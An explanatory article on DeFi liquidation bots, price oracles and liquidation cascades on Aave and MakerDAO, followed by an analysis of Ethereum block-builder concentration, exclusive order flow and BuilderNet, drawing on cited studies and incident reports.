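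If the bot pays with a flash loan, it must immediately sell some of the ETH to repay the loan, and that sale affects the market price. *When the Peg Breaks* (Li and Xu, 2026) shows that a liquidation is profitable only if the sale moves the price by less than the bonus divided by one plus the bonus. With a 5% bonus, the limit is about 4.8%. If the market is too thin to keep the price move under that limit, no bot has a reason to liquidate.

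The lenders have a limited margin of safety. In the example, the collateral covers both the debt and the bonus until ETH falls to $1,575, which is 16% below the price at which liquidation becomes possible. Below $1,575, each partial liquidation leaves the remaining loan with less collateral per dollar of debt. Below $1,500, the collateral is worth less than the debt, and the lenders bear the shortfall, called bad debt, unless someone else covers it.

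Liquidation depends on the protocol having the right price. A smart contract can't look up the price of ETH, so it reads one from a price feed, also called an oracle. Aave mostly uses feeds from Chainlink, a network whose operators collect prices elsewhere and post the median on the chain. Each feed updates only when the price has moved by a set amount or a set time has passed. For ETH on Ethereum in October 2025, the thresholds were 0.5% and one hour (Sevim and Torres, 2026, *Signals and Spoils*). A loan therefore becomes open to liquidation when the feed updates, which may be some time after the market moved. Each liquidation bot is built to get its transaction in right after that update.

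### Competition and fees

This business was crowded in its early years. Qin and colleagues counted 28,138 liquidations by 2,011 addresses on Aave, Compound, dYdX and MakerDAO in the two years ending in April 2021. These sold $807 million of collateral and earned the liquidators about $64 million. Liquidators paid an above-average transaction fee in 74% of the liquidations with a fixed bonus. The busiest address made about $742,000 from 2,482 liquidations, while the most profitable made $5.84 million from only 112.

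More recent data show that liquidation is moderately concentrated. *A Multi-Venue Solana/DeFi Microstructure Data Corpus* (2026) covers 18,750 liquidations on Aave's current Ethereum version in 2023, 2024 and 2026, of which the top five liquidators carried out 46%. Liquidation is less concentrated than arbitrage against centralised exchanges, so Aave's lenders depend less on any one bot, but five operators with similar software could still fail on the same day.

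On layer-2 chains, bots can't see a price update coming, so many of them guess when one will arrive. Sevim and Torres studied 2,986 Aave liquidations across Ethereum, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism on October 10, 2025, the day of a severe crash. On the three layer-2 chains, they called a liquidator speculative if it sent identical transactions in the same block as a successful liquidation or in a neighbouring one. Of the 113 liquidators on those chains, 64 were speculative, and they made 39% of the liquidations.

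In one day, the busiest bot on Arbitrum completed 215 liquidations, about half of them in the same block as the price update that made them possible. More than 14,000 of its speculative transactions, or 99%, failed, but it still made about $314,000. One bot on Base typically sent 382 identical transactions per block and kept this up for at least 21 blocks in a row. All the liquidators that Sevim and Torres analysed made a profit that day, but those that didn't speculate generally earned more, partly because they wasted less on fees.

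Differences between price feeds make it easier to guess when a liquidation is coming. Sevim and Torres replayed the day's liquidations using Optimism's prices and found that, in about two-thirds of cases, these signalled a coming liquidation on Arbitrum before Arbitrum's own feed did, with an average warning of 19 seconds. A bot could watch Optimism and start sending transactions on Arbitrum.

On Ethereum, Smart Value Recapture (SVR) now auctions the right to liquidate loans right after some Chainlink price updates. Searchers submit sealed bids, and the proceeds go to Aave and Chainlink. During a week of falling prices around the start of February 2026, SVR liquidations seized $118 million of collateral and raised $2.8 million, according to Chaos Labs' *Aave Emerges Net Positive After Market Stress* (2026). If these liquidations earned that week's average bonus, searchers paid about half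 of it in bids. That is a much smaller share than they bid in highly competitive arbitrage, perhaps because a liquidator also has to sell a large amount of collateral in a falling market.

### March 2020: bots that stopped

MakerDAO lends a dollar token called DAI against collateral. In 2020 it auctioned the collateral of failing loans. Bidders first competed by offering to repay more of the debt for all the collateral. Once a bid covered the whole debt, they competed by accepting less collateral, and the borrower got back the rest. An auction could last for hours, during which a bidder's DAI stayed locked up.

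This design needed at least two bidders, and often there were barely that many. Qin and colleagues found an average of 1.99 per auction.

On March 12, 2020, the price of ETH fell by more than 40%. Darlin, Papadis and Tassiulas (2020), in *Optimal Bidding Strategy for Maker Auctions*, count almost 4,000 auctions that day, with a total value of about $10.4 million. So many people were trying to trade that transaction fees soared, and many bots could not get their bids into a block. The few remaining bidders could win with bids of zero. The collateral sold for zero is usually put at about $8.3 million, and borrowers who might have recovered part of their deposit received none of it.

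Software failure was part of the cause. Qin and colleagues report that liquidation bots didn't adjust properly to the congestion, which let people bidding by hand win auctions at negligible cost. Liquidators on MakerDAO made $13.1 million that month, about a fifth of what Qin and colleagues recorded for all four protocols over two years. An off switch would not have helped that day, because the losses came from too many bots having already stopped.

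MakerDAO later replaced the auction with Liquidations 2.0, which, according to *StableSims* (Kirillov and Chung, 2022), starts with a high price based on the price feed and lowers it until someone buys. The sale settles immediately, so a bot can pay with a flash loan and no longer needs a stock of DAI. If the price drops too far or the auction runs too long, someone must restart it from a fresh feed price, so a lone bidder can wait for a discount but can't win the collateral for nothing.

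Somebody still has to start and restart these auctions, so MakerDAO pays them a flat fee plus a percentage of the debt. Kirillov and Chung simulated different payments using market data from May 19, 2021, a day with many liquidations. With a flat fee of 100 DAI and 0.1% of the debt, a failing loan waited about 71 minutes on average. Raising the flat fee to 500 DAI cut the wait to about 11 minutes, close to the fastest the simulation allowed, but raised total payments from roughly 4,700 to 18,400 DAI. The simulation reasonably assumed that bots act only when the payment exceeds the transaction fee, but it left out most of the network congestion that caused the trouble in 2020.

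Congestion remains a weak point for any protocol that relies on outside liquidators. Zbandut and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Vault as a credit instrument* that block space becomes expensive just when loans are failing. A bot won't pay a $400 fee to earn $375. Qin and colleagues found that even on an ordinary day at the end of April 2021, Compound had 350 loans that would not have been worth liquidating at a cost of $100 each. Cheap layer-2 transactions reduce this problem.

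### How forced selling feeds on itself

In a cascade, forced sales lower the price, the lower price triggers more liquidations, and these cause more forced sales. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, describes the process with a number called the branching ratio:

λ = k · ρ(p) · p

Here p is the price, k is the fraction by which the price falls for each dollar of forced selling, and ρ(p) is the dollar value of positions that must be sold for each dollar the price falls from p. The result, λ, is the average amount of further selling that one dollar of forced selling causes.

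Some measured values make this easier to picture. During the worst half hour of the October 2025 crash on one exchange, $100 million of forced selling lowered the price by about 0.33%. Each fall of 1% forced another $59 million of sales. The original $100 million therefore caused about $20 million more, which means that λ was about 0.2. That $20 million would cause another $4 million, and so on. If V is the initial forced selling and λ stays constant and below 1, the total is

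V + λV + λ²V + … = V / (1 − λ)

| Branching ratio λ | Total selling from an initial $100 million |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | $118 million |
| 0.5 | $200 million |
| 0.9 | $1 billion |

At a ratio of 1 or more, the sum has no limit. Selling would continue until the vulnerable positions ran out or enough new buyers arrived.

The ratio varies between tokens and can change within minutes. A thin market raises k. For example, in early 2026 Aave liquidated a holder who accounted for most of the BAL, the token of the exchange Balancer, pledged as collateral across lending markets. Chaos Labs says this liquidation drove the price down 60% within two hours.

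A cluster of loans with similar liquidation prices raises ρ. On December 4, 2026, ETH fell 12.7% in a day to about $1,417. Liquidations hit three Aave positions involving $44.7 million of ETH within two hours, according to EconoTimes' *Three Positions on Aave Liquidated, Involving 31,636 Ether (ETH)*. Three larger positions, totaling $297 million of ETH, had liquidation prices between $1,388 and $1,396. A further fall of about 2% would have exposed all three to liquidation.

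A liquidator might cause the first fall on purpose. *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* (Sadeghi and Feinstein, 2026) models a protocol that takes its price directly from one automated market maker. An attacker sells a large amount of the collateral token into the market maker's pool, liquidates loans at the depressed price, and buys the tokens back, all in one block. In the model, a high enough trading fee at the pool makes this unprofitable. Leading protocols avoid taking prices directly from one market maker, so the attack is mainly a danger for smaller ones.

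### One cascade, measured from inside

On October 10, 2025, the US government announced large tariffs on Chinese imports. Bitcoin dropped from $116,500 to $102,700 in half an hour and ETH lost about 20%, according to Chaos Labs (2025). *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) reports that forced closures of positions bought with borrowed money exceeded $19 billion within 24 hours, the largest such total in crypto's history.

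Most of these closures happened on exchanges for perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. On these exchanges the operator's own system closes failing positions, so searchers don't compete to do it. The crash is therefore better evidence about cascades in general than about liquidation bots.

Hyperliquid, one of the larger of these exchanges, runs on its own blockchain and publishes every forced sale. Garcia Seuma used these records to estimate the branching ratio in three ways.

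Multiplying the measured price impact by the density of vulnerable positions gave a ratio of 0.03 on the day before the crash, 0.195 in the first half hour and 0.03 again by late evening. Comparing totals gave a similar result, since forced sales on the order book reached $644 million in the first half hour and a total of $733 million after 15.7 hours, which implies a ratio of 0.12. The third method, based on the timing of forced sales, gives inflated results even in calm markets, but its ratio fell from about 0.56 to 0.28 during the crash.

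About 88% of the forced selling came within 30 minutes. Hyperliquid's backstop, a fund that takes over failing positions without selling them on the order book, absorbed 63% of the total. In the worst minute, it absorbed $576 million of the $641 million. Garcia Seuma concludes that a sudden outside shock caused most of the damage and that the chain reaction added relatively little.

This is the most direct measurement of a large crypto cascade so far, but it covers one event on one exchange and comes from one author. The backstop reduced the effect Garcia Seuma was measuring, so an exchange without one might have had a higher ratio. The estimate also doesn't count feedback between exchanges. A forced sale on Hyperliquid can trigger another on Binance, which can then lower the price on Hyperliquid again. The comparison of totals treats everything in the first half hour as the initial shock,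 although automated systems can go through many rounds of selling in that time.

The ratio is also a poor warning signal. Garcia Seuma tested it on seven crashes between 2022 and 2025. It didn't reliably rise more before a crash than before similar declines that didn't lead to one, and a higher ratio beforehand didn't predict more amplification. The formula describes how a cascade works, but nobody has shown that it can predict one.

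### How Aave's lenders fared

Aave's liquidations on October 10 came to about $180 million, roughly 1% of the day's total across crypto. Even if bots had sold all of that collateral immediately, they could have caused only a small part of the fall in major coins. They did protect the lenders. Chaos Labs (2025) had reported the same outcome after a sharp fall in April, and later figures from early 2026 are better still:

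| Period | Liquidated on Aave | Bad debt |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, 24 hours | more than $110 million | no new bad debt |
| October 10, 2025 | about $180 million | about $500,000, including expected losses |
| One week around the start of February 2026 | $202 million | about $30,000 |

Chaos Labs managed risk for Aave in this period and was partly assessing its own work. The liquidations are public on the chain, however, and the bad debt was a tiny fraction of the amount liquidated, less than 0.3% in October.

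Aave's founder, Stani Kulechov, said the protocol had "operated flawlessly" and liquidated a record $180 million in one hour without human intervention (The Defiant, 2025). The amount can only be a record for a single hour, because Blockworks, a crypto research and news company, gives totals of $272 million for August 2024 and $204 million for February 2025. "Flawlessly" is too generous, because the SVR system delayed price updates for some tokens by five blocks, or about a minute. When the new prices arrived, the feed for Aave's own token was off by 45% and the feed for LINK, Chainlink's token, was off by 32%.

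The market recovered soon afterwards, which kept the delay from causing larger losses. Chaos Labs warned that late liquidations could have increased the bad debt if prices had kept falling. Most of the losses involved loans of two thinly traded tokens, CRV and ENS, where someone had borrowed against out-of-date prices. One remaining position had $2 of collateral against about $88,000 of debt, and no bot will liquidate a loan like that because there is nothing left to earn.

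Longer-run evidence on whether liquidations drive depositors away is mixed. *Automated Risk Management Mechanisms in DeFi Lending Protocols* (Iftikhar, Wei and Cartlidge, 2025) examined Aave and Compound from 2021 to 2024. In the older versions on Ethereum, a 1% rise in liquidations was associated with a 0.01% fall in the value held by the protocol. In the newer versions, it was associated with a rise of 0.02% on Ethereum and 0.07% on Arbitrum. The paper attributes the change to better risk controls and cheaper transactions. But a growing protocol has both more deposits and more loans to liquidate, so the positive figures may partly reflect growth.

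### When the price is wrong

A liquidation bot acts on the price in the feed, even if that price is wrong. On March 10, 2026, an automated tool that adjusts Aave's price settings lowered Aave's price for wstETH, a token that represents ETH deposited with validators, by about 2.85%. LlamaRisk, one of Aave's risk advisers, noticed the resulting liquidations within minutes, and its *Post-Mortem* (2026) puts them at about $26.6 million.

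The error affected 34 accounts, which lost 10,938 wstETH, according to The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026). The tool had combined an exchange rate with a timestamp that didn't match it. An error of this size could make a loan eligible for liquidation only if its health factor was already below about 1.03. The bots followed the protocol's rules, but the loans they liquidated were still sound at the correct price. Chaos Labs, which operated the feed, accepted responsibility in its *Post-Mortem*, and Aave's users were to receive compensation.

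Some protocols avoid unnecessary liquidations by fixing the price they use for a token that is supposed to stay at $1. In October 2025, Aave valued USDe, a dollar token, at the price of the better-known USDT, so loans backed by USDe were not liquidated when USDe briefly dropped below $0.70 on Binance. Blockworks notes that this exposed lenders to risk, because they would have faced bad debt if USDe's reserves had really been impaired.

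Li and Xu describe what happens when such a token doesn't recover. Suppose its market price falls to $0.50, while a protocol still prices it at $1 and lets people borrow 80% of that. Someone can buy a million tokens for $500,000, borrow $800,000 against them and never repay. Bots can't liquidate the loan because it still has enough collateral at the protocol's price.

Two cases show who loses money when a lending market tracks a the falling price of a token and when it keeps the price fixed. In March 2023 the dollar token USDC fell to about $0.88, and Aave's price feed fell with it. Borrowers lost collateral at depressed prices shortly before USDC recovered, but bad debt was only about $300,000. In March 2026 an attacker used a stolen key to create unbacked units of USR, another dollar token. Several lending markets kept valuing USR at $1, so no one could liquidate the loans, and lenders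 lost $8.55 million.

Li and Xu examined 15 events between August 2023 and August 2026 in which lending markets valued a falling token above its market price. They put total losses at $687 million, and lenders who had never owned the token bore 66% of that. The largest loss on Aave came in April 2026, when a forged message released 116,500 units of rsETH, a token linked to ETH. The attacker used them as collateral, and Aave's lenders lost about $195 million, nearly 400 times the bad debt from the October crash. Faster liquidation would not have prevented this, because the attacker borrowed the money while the market still treated the tokens as genuine, and it was gone before anyone could liquidate the loans.

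### Would pausing liquidations help?

Borrowers have good reason to want a pause during a crash. In the discussion under the Chaos Labs report on October 10, one borrower described losing about 16,960 LINK in a liquidation that repaid $157,266 of debt. The price worked out to about $9.92 per LINK, near the bottom of a fall that soon reversed. Other participants replied that LINK had traded lower on Binance and that Aave would not refund the loss. If liquidations had stopped for an hour, this borrower might have kept the collateral.

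But nobody knows during a crash whether the price will recover. The loan from the start of this section shows what is at stake when ETH reaches $1,850:

| What ETH does next | If a bot liquidates half the loan at $1,850 | If liquidations stop |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers to $2,000 | The borrower is about $1,014 worse off than with a pause. | The borrower keeps all 10 ETH and the lenders are safe. |
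| Falls another 20%, to $1,480 | The remaining collateral still covers the debt and a second bonus. | The collateral is worth $200 less than the debt, and a bot that takes its bonus leaves about $905 of bad debt. |

Pausing liquidations helps the borrower if prices recover, but lenders bear the losses if prices keep falling. ETH fell by about 20% in half an hour on October 10, so even a short pause can use up the extra collateral that protects lenders.

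A pause can also make the next round of selling worse. Loans continue to fail during the pause, and bots can liquidate all of them at once when it ends. October's late price updates had a similar effect on a small scale, combining several minor adjustments into a single jump of 30% or more. Lenders may also try to withdraw before the losses arrive. Li and Xu show that in a damaged lending market, depositors who withdraw early get all their money back, leaving the whole loss to those who stay.

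The argument for a pause is much stronger when the price is wrong. In March 2026, stopping wstETH liquidations until the price feed was correct would have protected borrowers without putting lenders at much risk. A protocol can also stop new loans, and Li and Xu argue that only an immediate pause can stop people from borrowing against a token that the protocol overvalues. Each step of such borrowing is an ordinary transaction, so the contracts cannot distinguish it from other borrowing.

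Either measure works only if someone has the power to act within minutes. Many protocols deliberately delay changes to their settings so that users can object or leave first. Zbandut and Goldstein warn that these delays keep operators from stepping in during a crisis, so a protocol has to grant any emergency powers in advance.

Protocols can also reduce how much bots sell at once. A participant in the Aave discussion said that the next version, Aave v4, would use gentler liquidation auctions. Smaller liquidations would have saved the borrower in the example up to $312.50 in bonus at $1,850, but they need more transactions when block space is expensive. Hyperliquid's backstop avoids that trade-off by closing positions promptly while keeping most of them off the order book. But the people who fund it take over the positions and lose money if the price keeps falling.

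## Why do a few block builders now stand between the bots and the chain?

By mid-2026, three block builders were assembling about 96% of the blocks in Ethereum's builder auction, so almost every searcher had to send its trades through at least one of them. This concentration began with bots publicly outbidding each other on fees. Searchers then moved their bids into private channels, validators handed block assembly to specialists, and the specialists with the best private transactions outbid the rest.

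### From public bids to private bundles

When bots bid against each other publicly on fees, rivals could copy their trades, and losing bids still cost money. In early 2021 Flashbots launched a private auction that avoided both problems. A searcher put its transactions into a bundle, an ordered set that must go into the block together or not at all, and attached a sealed bid. Flashbots passed the bundles to miners who ran its software, and each miner picked the ones that paid best. Losing bundles never reached the chain, so they cost the searcher nothing.

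The miner could still read every bundle and take the trade for itself. Flashbots defended against this mainly by threatening to cut off any miner that did it. This was workable while a few large mining pools produced most blocks, but it became much harder in September 2022, when Ethereum replaced its miners with hundreds of thousands of validators, many of them anonymous.

The switch raised a second worry, that large professional validators could earn more than small ones and gradually crowd them out, because extracting MEV takes capital, skill and computing power. *Decentralization of Ethereum’s Builder Market* (2024) describes Ethereum's remedy, proposer-builder separation. The validator whose turn it is to propose a block holds an auction in which builders compete to supply a finished one. Flashbots' MEV-Boost software has run this auction since the switch, outside Ethereum's own protocol.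 MEV-Boost accounted for more than 92.5% of blocks in December 2025, according to *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

A validator running one computer at home can now sell its block for about as much as a large company can, and the rewards for capital and skill go to the builders instead.

### One bundle's route to the chain

Suppose a searcher finds an arbitrage worth $450 and bids $405 for it. The bundle passes through several hands:

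1. **Searcher to builder.** The searcher sends the bundle over a private connection. The builder receives it as plain text, so it can read both the trade and the bid. It can drop the bundle, hold it back for a later block, or replace it with its own version of the trade.
2. **Builder to relay.** The builder combines the bundle with other transactions, adds a payment to the validator at the end, and submits the block to one or more relays. A relay is an intermediary that both sides trust. It can read the whole block, so it could copy a trade, reject the block (some relays have rejected blocks containing sanctioned addresses) or simply pass it on too slowly.
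3. **Relay to validator.** The relay shows the validator only the size of the bid and the block's header, a short summary that doesn't reveal the transactions. The validator signs the header with the highest bid. It can't copy a trade it hasn't seen, and signing a second block for the same slot would cost it part of its deposit, although one validator got around this protection in 2023 by exploiting a flaw in a relay.
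4. **Relay to network.** Once it has the signature, the relay releases the full block and the other validators vote on it. If the relay fails to release the block, the slot can end up empty and the arbitrage doesn't happen.

This all happens within a 12-second slot, and builders keep sending improved blocks until the end. *How Exclusive are Ethereum Transactions?* (Pahari and Canidio, 2025) examines every block that builders submitted to the Agnostic relay during eight minutes in December 2024. Agnostic received an average of 539 blocks per auction, only 28% of the blocks that builders sent to the major relays for those auctions.

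Delay matters because prices elsewhere keep moving, so a builder that can bid later knows more about what its arbitrage is worth. In the Agnostic data, checking a block took a median of 0.76 seconds. Relays now offer a shortcut called optimistic relaying, which *Competing Auctions in Intermediated Markets* (2026) describes. The relay skips the check for a builder that has posted collateral, and if the block turns out to be invalid, it uses the collateral to compensate the validator. *The Block Auction Infrastructure Race*, a post on Flashbots' forum, reports that the top builders also moved their machines closer to the relays. Ethereum's developers plan to make the protocol less dependent on relays. In *Glamsterdam Enshrines Proposer-Builder Separation*, Chowdhary (2026) reported that they would try this change on a test network in late October.

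The harm one builder can do by dropping a bundle depends on its share of blocks. A searcher can send the same bundle to every builder, so a refusal matters only in the slots that the refusing builder wins. If that builder wins half of all slots, the searcher waits one extra slot, or 12 seconds, on average. A liquidation may still be available by then, but someone else will usually have taken an arbitrage.

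### Why users and searchers left the mempool

Ordinary users left the public mempool mainly to avoid sandwich attacks. A wallet or trading website can send their transactions to a private service, which forwards them to builders without broadcasting them. Some services also pay rebates by giving the transaction to any builder that agrees to return a fixed share of the priority fee, usually 90%.

The rebate doesn't necessarily reach the user. Rosenmayr and Samadi found that people who swap tokens in the MetaMask wallet now pay an average priority fee of $1.20, up from about $0.15 in early 2024. MetaMask users generally don't receive the rebates. Wallets often suggest the fee that their users accept, and Rosenmayr and Samadi see a possible conflict of interest because a wallet that keeps the rebate earns more when its users overpay.

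Searchers have more to gain from secrecy, and many go straight to a builder. According to Greenfield, only builders can offer some services these searchers want, such as an exact position in the block, execution only if some condition holds, and a refund when they overbid.

By Rosenmayr and Samadi's count, 92% of trading volume on decentralised exchanges now avoids the mempool, a shift that benefits their publisher, Greenfield, as a part-owner of Titan's parent company. The proportion is much lower if every transaction counts equally, whatever its value. *Expanding Mempool Perspectives*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, put it at about 35%. Pahari and Canidio's sample shows how far the two measures can diverge:

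| Route to the block | Share of transactions | Share of fees |
|---|---|---|
| Public mempool | 74.0% | 5% |
| Private, seen in several builders' blocks | 14.5% | 11% |
| Exclusive, seen in only one builder's blocks | 11.5% | 84% |

The mempool still carries most transactions, but very little of what builders compete for.

Private routes can also fail to protect users. Pahari and Canidio found 12 transactions, apparently from ordinary users, that only one builder had at first. That builder lost two or three auctions in a row, and the transactions then appeared in the public mempool. Their senders waited longer and were exposed anyway, and one seems to have suffered a sandwich attack. Pahari and Canidio suspect that a private service gave the transactions to a single builder, then sent them to the mempool when that builder kept losing.

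### How the market narrowed

In late 2022 no builder had more than 20% of the market. Zhang and colleagues divide what followed into stages. At first, builders with ties to validators or fast relay networks did well. For most of 2023 builders competed on software, which rivals could imitate by studying the finished blocks. From October 2023 builders with transactions nobody else could include had the advantage. By September 2024 Titan and Beaverbuild together had 87.7% of the market.

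The names have changed since then. The most detailed recent figures come from the data company Rated, whose *PBS Landscape* page covered roughly a day's worth of blocks around June 2026:

| Builder | Share of blocks |
|---|---|
| Titan | 50.6% |
| BuilderNet | 29.9% |
| Quasar | 15.5% |
| All others | 4.0% |

Other counts from 2026 also put Titan's share at about half. Its share of builder surplus, the money builders have left after paying validators, is larger. *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part II* (Rosenmayr and Samadi, 2026) puts it at 80–85%. For every dollar Titan paid validators, it kept more than 80 cents, compared with about 20 cents at most other builders.

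Surplus overstates profit, because builders later refund some of it to the searchers and apps that sent them transactions, and these refunds are hard to trace on the chain. Titan's staff also reviewed the study before publication. Still, the gap between half of the blocks and more than four-fifths of the surplus is large. Rosenmayr and Samadi also count as surplus the $34 million fee that Titan received from the disastrous Aave swap of March 2026.

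A builder can keep so much because the auction only requires it to beat the second-best block. Suppose two builders both have transactions worth 0.10 ETH, and one of them also has an exclusive transaction worth 0.05 ETH:

```
rival's highest possible bid:      0.10 ETH
value of the winner's block:       0.15 ETH
winner bids just over 0.10 ETH and keeps almost 0.05 ETH
```

If both builders had the extra transaction, each could bid up to 0.15 ETH, and the validator would receive nearly all of it. When only one builder has the transaction, that builder and the searcher can divide its value between themselves.

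### Is exclusive order flow to blame?

The usual explanation for why a few builders dominate is a chicken-and-egg problem. A builder needs exclusive transactions to win blocks, but a searcher has little reason to rely on a builder that rarely wins. A transaction sent only to a builder that wins 5% of auctions waits an average of 20 slots, or four minutes, compared with 24 seconds for a builder that wins half. Newcomers therefore struggle to attract the transactions that would help them grow.

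To measure how much exclusive flow matters, Zhang and colleagues examined 889 million transactions from September 2023 to August 2025. They grouped trades by the smart contract that received them and called each group an order flow. Then they compared where each flow's payments went with who was building blocks that week:

```
weekly score = [sum over builders of p × log(p / s)] × √(flow's payments that week)
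```

Here p is a builder's share of the flow's payments and s is its share of all blocks. If Titan builds half of the blocks and receives half of a flow's payments, there is no sign of a preference for Titan. If every builder's two shares match, the score is zero. The score rises when payments go disproportionately to one builder, and rises more if that builder is small. The square root gives larger flows more weight, so that a few chance transactions don't look like a deal. The flow's total is the sum of its weekly scores.

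Seventy-five flows scored high enough to count as exclusive, and they supplied 71% of builders' revenue from trading. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues chose 108.03 because it best separated 175 contracts whose type they already knew. Uniswap's public router scored just above it, at 108.07, and they removed it by hand. Its high score suggests that a very busy public contract can accumulate enough small deviations to look exclusive.

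Despite the 71%, Zhang and colleagues don't think exclusive flow is the root cause. Between October 2023 and October 2024, the market shares of Titan and Beaverbuild rose and fell with their income from exclusive flows. After that the link weakened, which they take as a sign that both builders had become large enough to attract searchers by size alone. Small builders with exclusive flows failed to grow. One arbitrage bot sent 97.4% of its 5,715 ETH in payments to a builder called "I can haz block?", which remained small.

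Zhang and colleagues blame the design of the auction for the concentration of block building. A bid that falls 0.001 ETH short earns nothing, so small advantages decide who gets the whole block. Larger builders have lower costs per block and see more transactions, while a newcomer must spend heavily before anyone sends it valuable trades. They conclude that concentration was inevitable once validators stopped building their own blocks.

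A finished block doesn't show whether losing builders had the same transactions. Pahari and Canidio also looked at losing blocks, so they could see which transactions only one builder had. Those transactions paid 84% of the fees, or 77% if near-identical trades that a searcher sent to several builders count as shared. This strongly supports the first half of the usual explanation, that exclusive transactions decide who wins.

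There is less support for the second half of the claim, that searchers are tied to particular builders. Only 7–8.4% of the value of exclusive transactions came from senders who used a single builder. Many searchers sent different trades to different builders, or sent them the same trade with different bids. When two builders received different bids for the same trade, the higher bid was on average 23% above the lower.

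That result is weaker than it appears. Pahari and Canidio identified senders by the contract they used, because searchers often rotate the accounts they send from. When they identified senders by account, the share from senders that used only one builder rose from about 8% to 49%. Their sample also contained only 7% of the blocks that Beaverbuild submitted during those minutes. SCP, a trading firm in the same group as Beaverbuild, was then sending its arbitrage only to Beaverbuild, so the sample largely missed one of the market's best-known exclusive relationships. The fees in question came to less than 15 ETH, so a few large trades could have changed the percentages. Canidio works at CoW Protocol, which has an interest in how trades reach builders.

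More recent evidence suggests that at least the largest customers strongly prefer particular builders. Rosenmayr and Samadi looked for addresses whose payments went to one builder far more often than its share of blocks would predict, and found five among the seven biggest spenders. Four of the five favoured Titan: Wintermute, the unidentified arbitrage searcher 0xbdb3ba, and the Telegram trading bots Maestro and Banana Gun. Twelve of the top 50 spenders favoured Titan.

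Beaverbuild's decline is the best test of the two explanations. In 2025, Beaverbuild and Titan each had about 40% of the market when Beaverbuild decided to close its own builder and join a shared one. It lost much of its order flow, and its market position as a result. If size alone could hold customers, this shouldn't have happened so quickly. Exclusive flow still mattered to a market leader, even after the period in which Zhang and colleagues saw the statistical link weaken.

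The auction's design explains why exclusive flow is so valuable, so the two accounts are less opposed than they seem. But "inevitable" is stronger than the evidence supports, because Zhang and colleagues had no market with different rules for comparison. Speed also matters. *From PBS to ePBS* (2026) models one fast and one slow builder and shows that the fast one can pay less to win, and can sometimes win even when its rival's block is worth more.

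Quasar's rise also shows that a newcomer can enter the market. It bought market share by subsidising blocks, paying validators more than the blocks earned. When this competition peaked, around September 2025, builders lost money on 70–82% of all blocks. Quasar later specialised in blocks that made almost no profit. It reached about 15% of the market this way, but Rosenmayr and Samadi found no sign that it had any exclusive deals, which suggests that a newcomer can win blocks much more easily than loyal customers.

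### BuilderNet and other proposed remedies

Beaverbuild closed its builder to join BuilderNet, which it had launched with Flashbots and Nethermind, an Ethereum software company. BuilderNet is a group of builders that share their order flow. They run in trusted execution environments, hardware designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading the transactions inside. In principle, a searcher can send a bundle to BuilderNet without trusting its operators. Blockworks' *Flashbots’ BuilderNet to address Ethereum block builder centralization* presented BuilderNet as an answer to the Beaverbuild–Titan duopoly and a way to return more MEV and fees to users.

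BuilderNet has also tried to limit the power of relays run by competing block builders. These relays may receive no more than 10% of BuilderNet's bids each week, according to *Updated MEV-Boost relay settings*, a discussion on Flashbots' forum.

Searchers didn't follow Beaverbuild to BuilderNet as its partners had hoped. Maestro eventually moved to Titan. Jaredfromsubway, the dominant sandwich bot, began sending its trades to most of the larger builders. SCP stayed with BuilderNet and lost most of its share of arbitrage against centralised exchanges, while Wintermute closed its own builder, moved to Titan and thrived. Rosenmayr and Samadi attribute the departures to BuilderNet's technical limits. Its operators had to run standard Flashbots code, without the custom services that big searchers wanted, and the protected hardware may have slowed them down. Greenfield has a stake in Titan's parent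 company, which is a reason for caution, but anyone can check the searchers' movements on the chain.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares, is one way to judge whether BuilderNet reduced concentration. A monopoly scores 1, and ten equal firms score 0.1.

| Date | How BuilderNet counts | Index |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Did not yet exist | at least 0.38 |
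| About June 2026 | One builder | 0.37 |
| About June 2026 | Two equal, independent builders | 0.32 |

The improvement is modest even on the most generous of these counts. Surplus is now split more unevenly because Titan no longer has an equal rival. Zhang and colleagues add that BuilderNet's members don't bid against one another and that the special hardware makes it harder for others to join. BuilderNet put a large part of block production on machines whose owners aren't supposed to be able to read the bundles, but the customers with the most valuable bundles mostly chose speed and custom service instead.

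Other proposals would change the auctions. In one, a relay would add compatible transactions from losing builders to the winning block. A transaction sent to only one builder could then reach the chain even if that builder lost, so a searcher would give up less by using a small builder.

Sarenche and Liu (2026), in *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets*, focus on the searchers. Today the highest bidder takes the whole opportunity, and a rival who found it too gets nothing. They would divide part of the reward according to the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that pays each participant its average contribution over every order in which the participants could have arrived. Suppose searcher A can make $100 from an opportunity and searcher B can make $90. Leaving the validator's share aside, the payments are:

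```
A arrives first:  A adds $100, B adds $0
B arrives first:  B adds $90,  A adds $10
average:          A receives $55, B receives $45
```

B can exploit this formula by submitting the same trade under two names. The formula then gives $40 to A and $30 to each of B's identities, so B's total rises from $45 to $60. Sarenche and Liu therefore limit how many submissions can share a reward, and destroy part of the money when there are too many. The scheme would also need a way to keep submissions secret until the deadline. It is still a proposal, and it might help builders only indirectly, by reducing their dependence on a few dominant searchers.

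### What a builder can do with a bundle it has seen

A builder that sees a profitable bundle can place its own version of the trade first. The searcher's version then fails, and under the usual rules for bundles the searcher pays nothing, so the builder gives up the bid in exchange for the profit from the trade. *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions* (Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026) notes that nothing in Ethereum's protocol prevents this.

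In their model, a builder can capture only part of an opportunity's value by copying, because some trades need special skill or equipment. They call that part γ. Copying is profitable when γ times the value is greater than the searcher's bid. For liquidations, they estimate γ at 0.88 and find that searchers bid 68% of the value on average. On a liquidation worth $10,000, the figures are:

```
searcher's bid:                        $6,800
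what the builder could get by copying: $8,800
builder's gain from copying:           $2,000
```

The searcher can protect itself by bidding $8,800, which makes copying pointless but cuts its own profit from $3,200 to $1,200. The higher bid is worthwhile only if the searcher expects the builder to copy more than 62.5% of such trades, so it may rationally keep bidding low even with a builder it does not fully trust.

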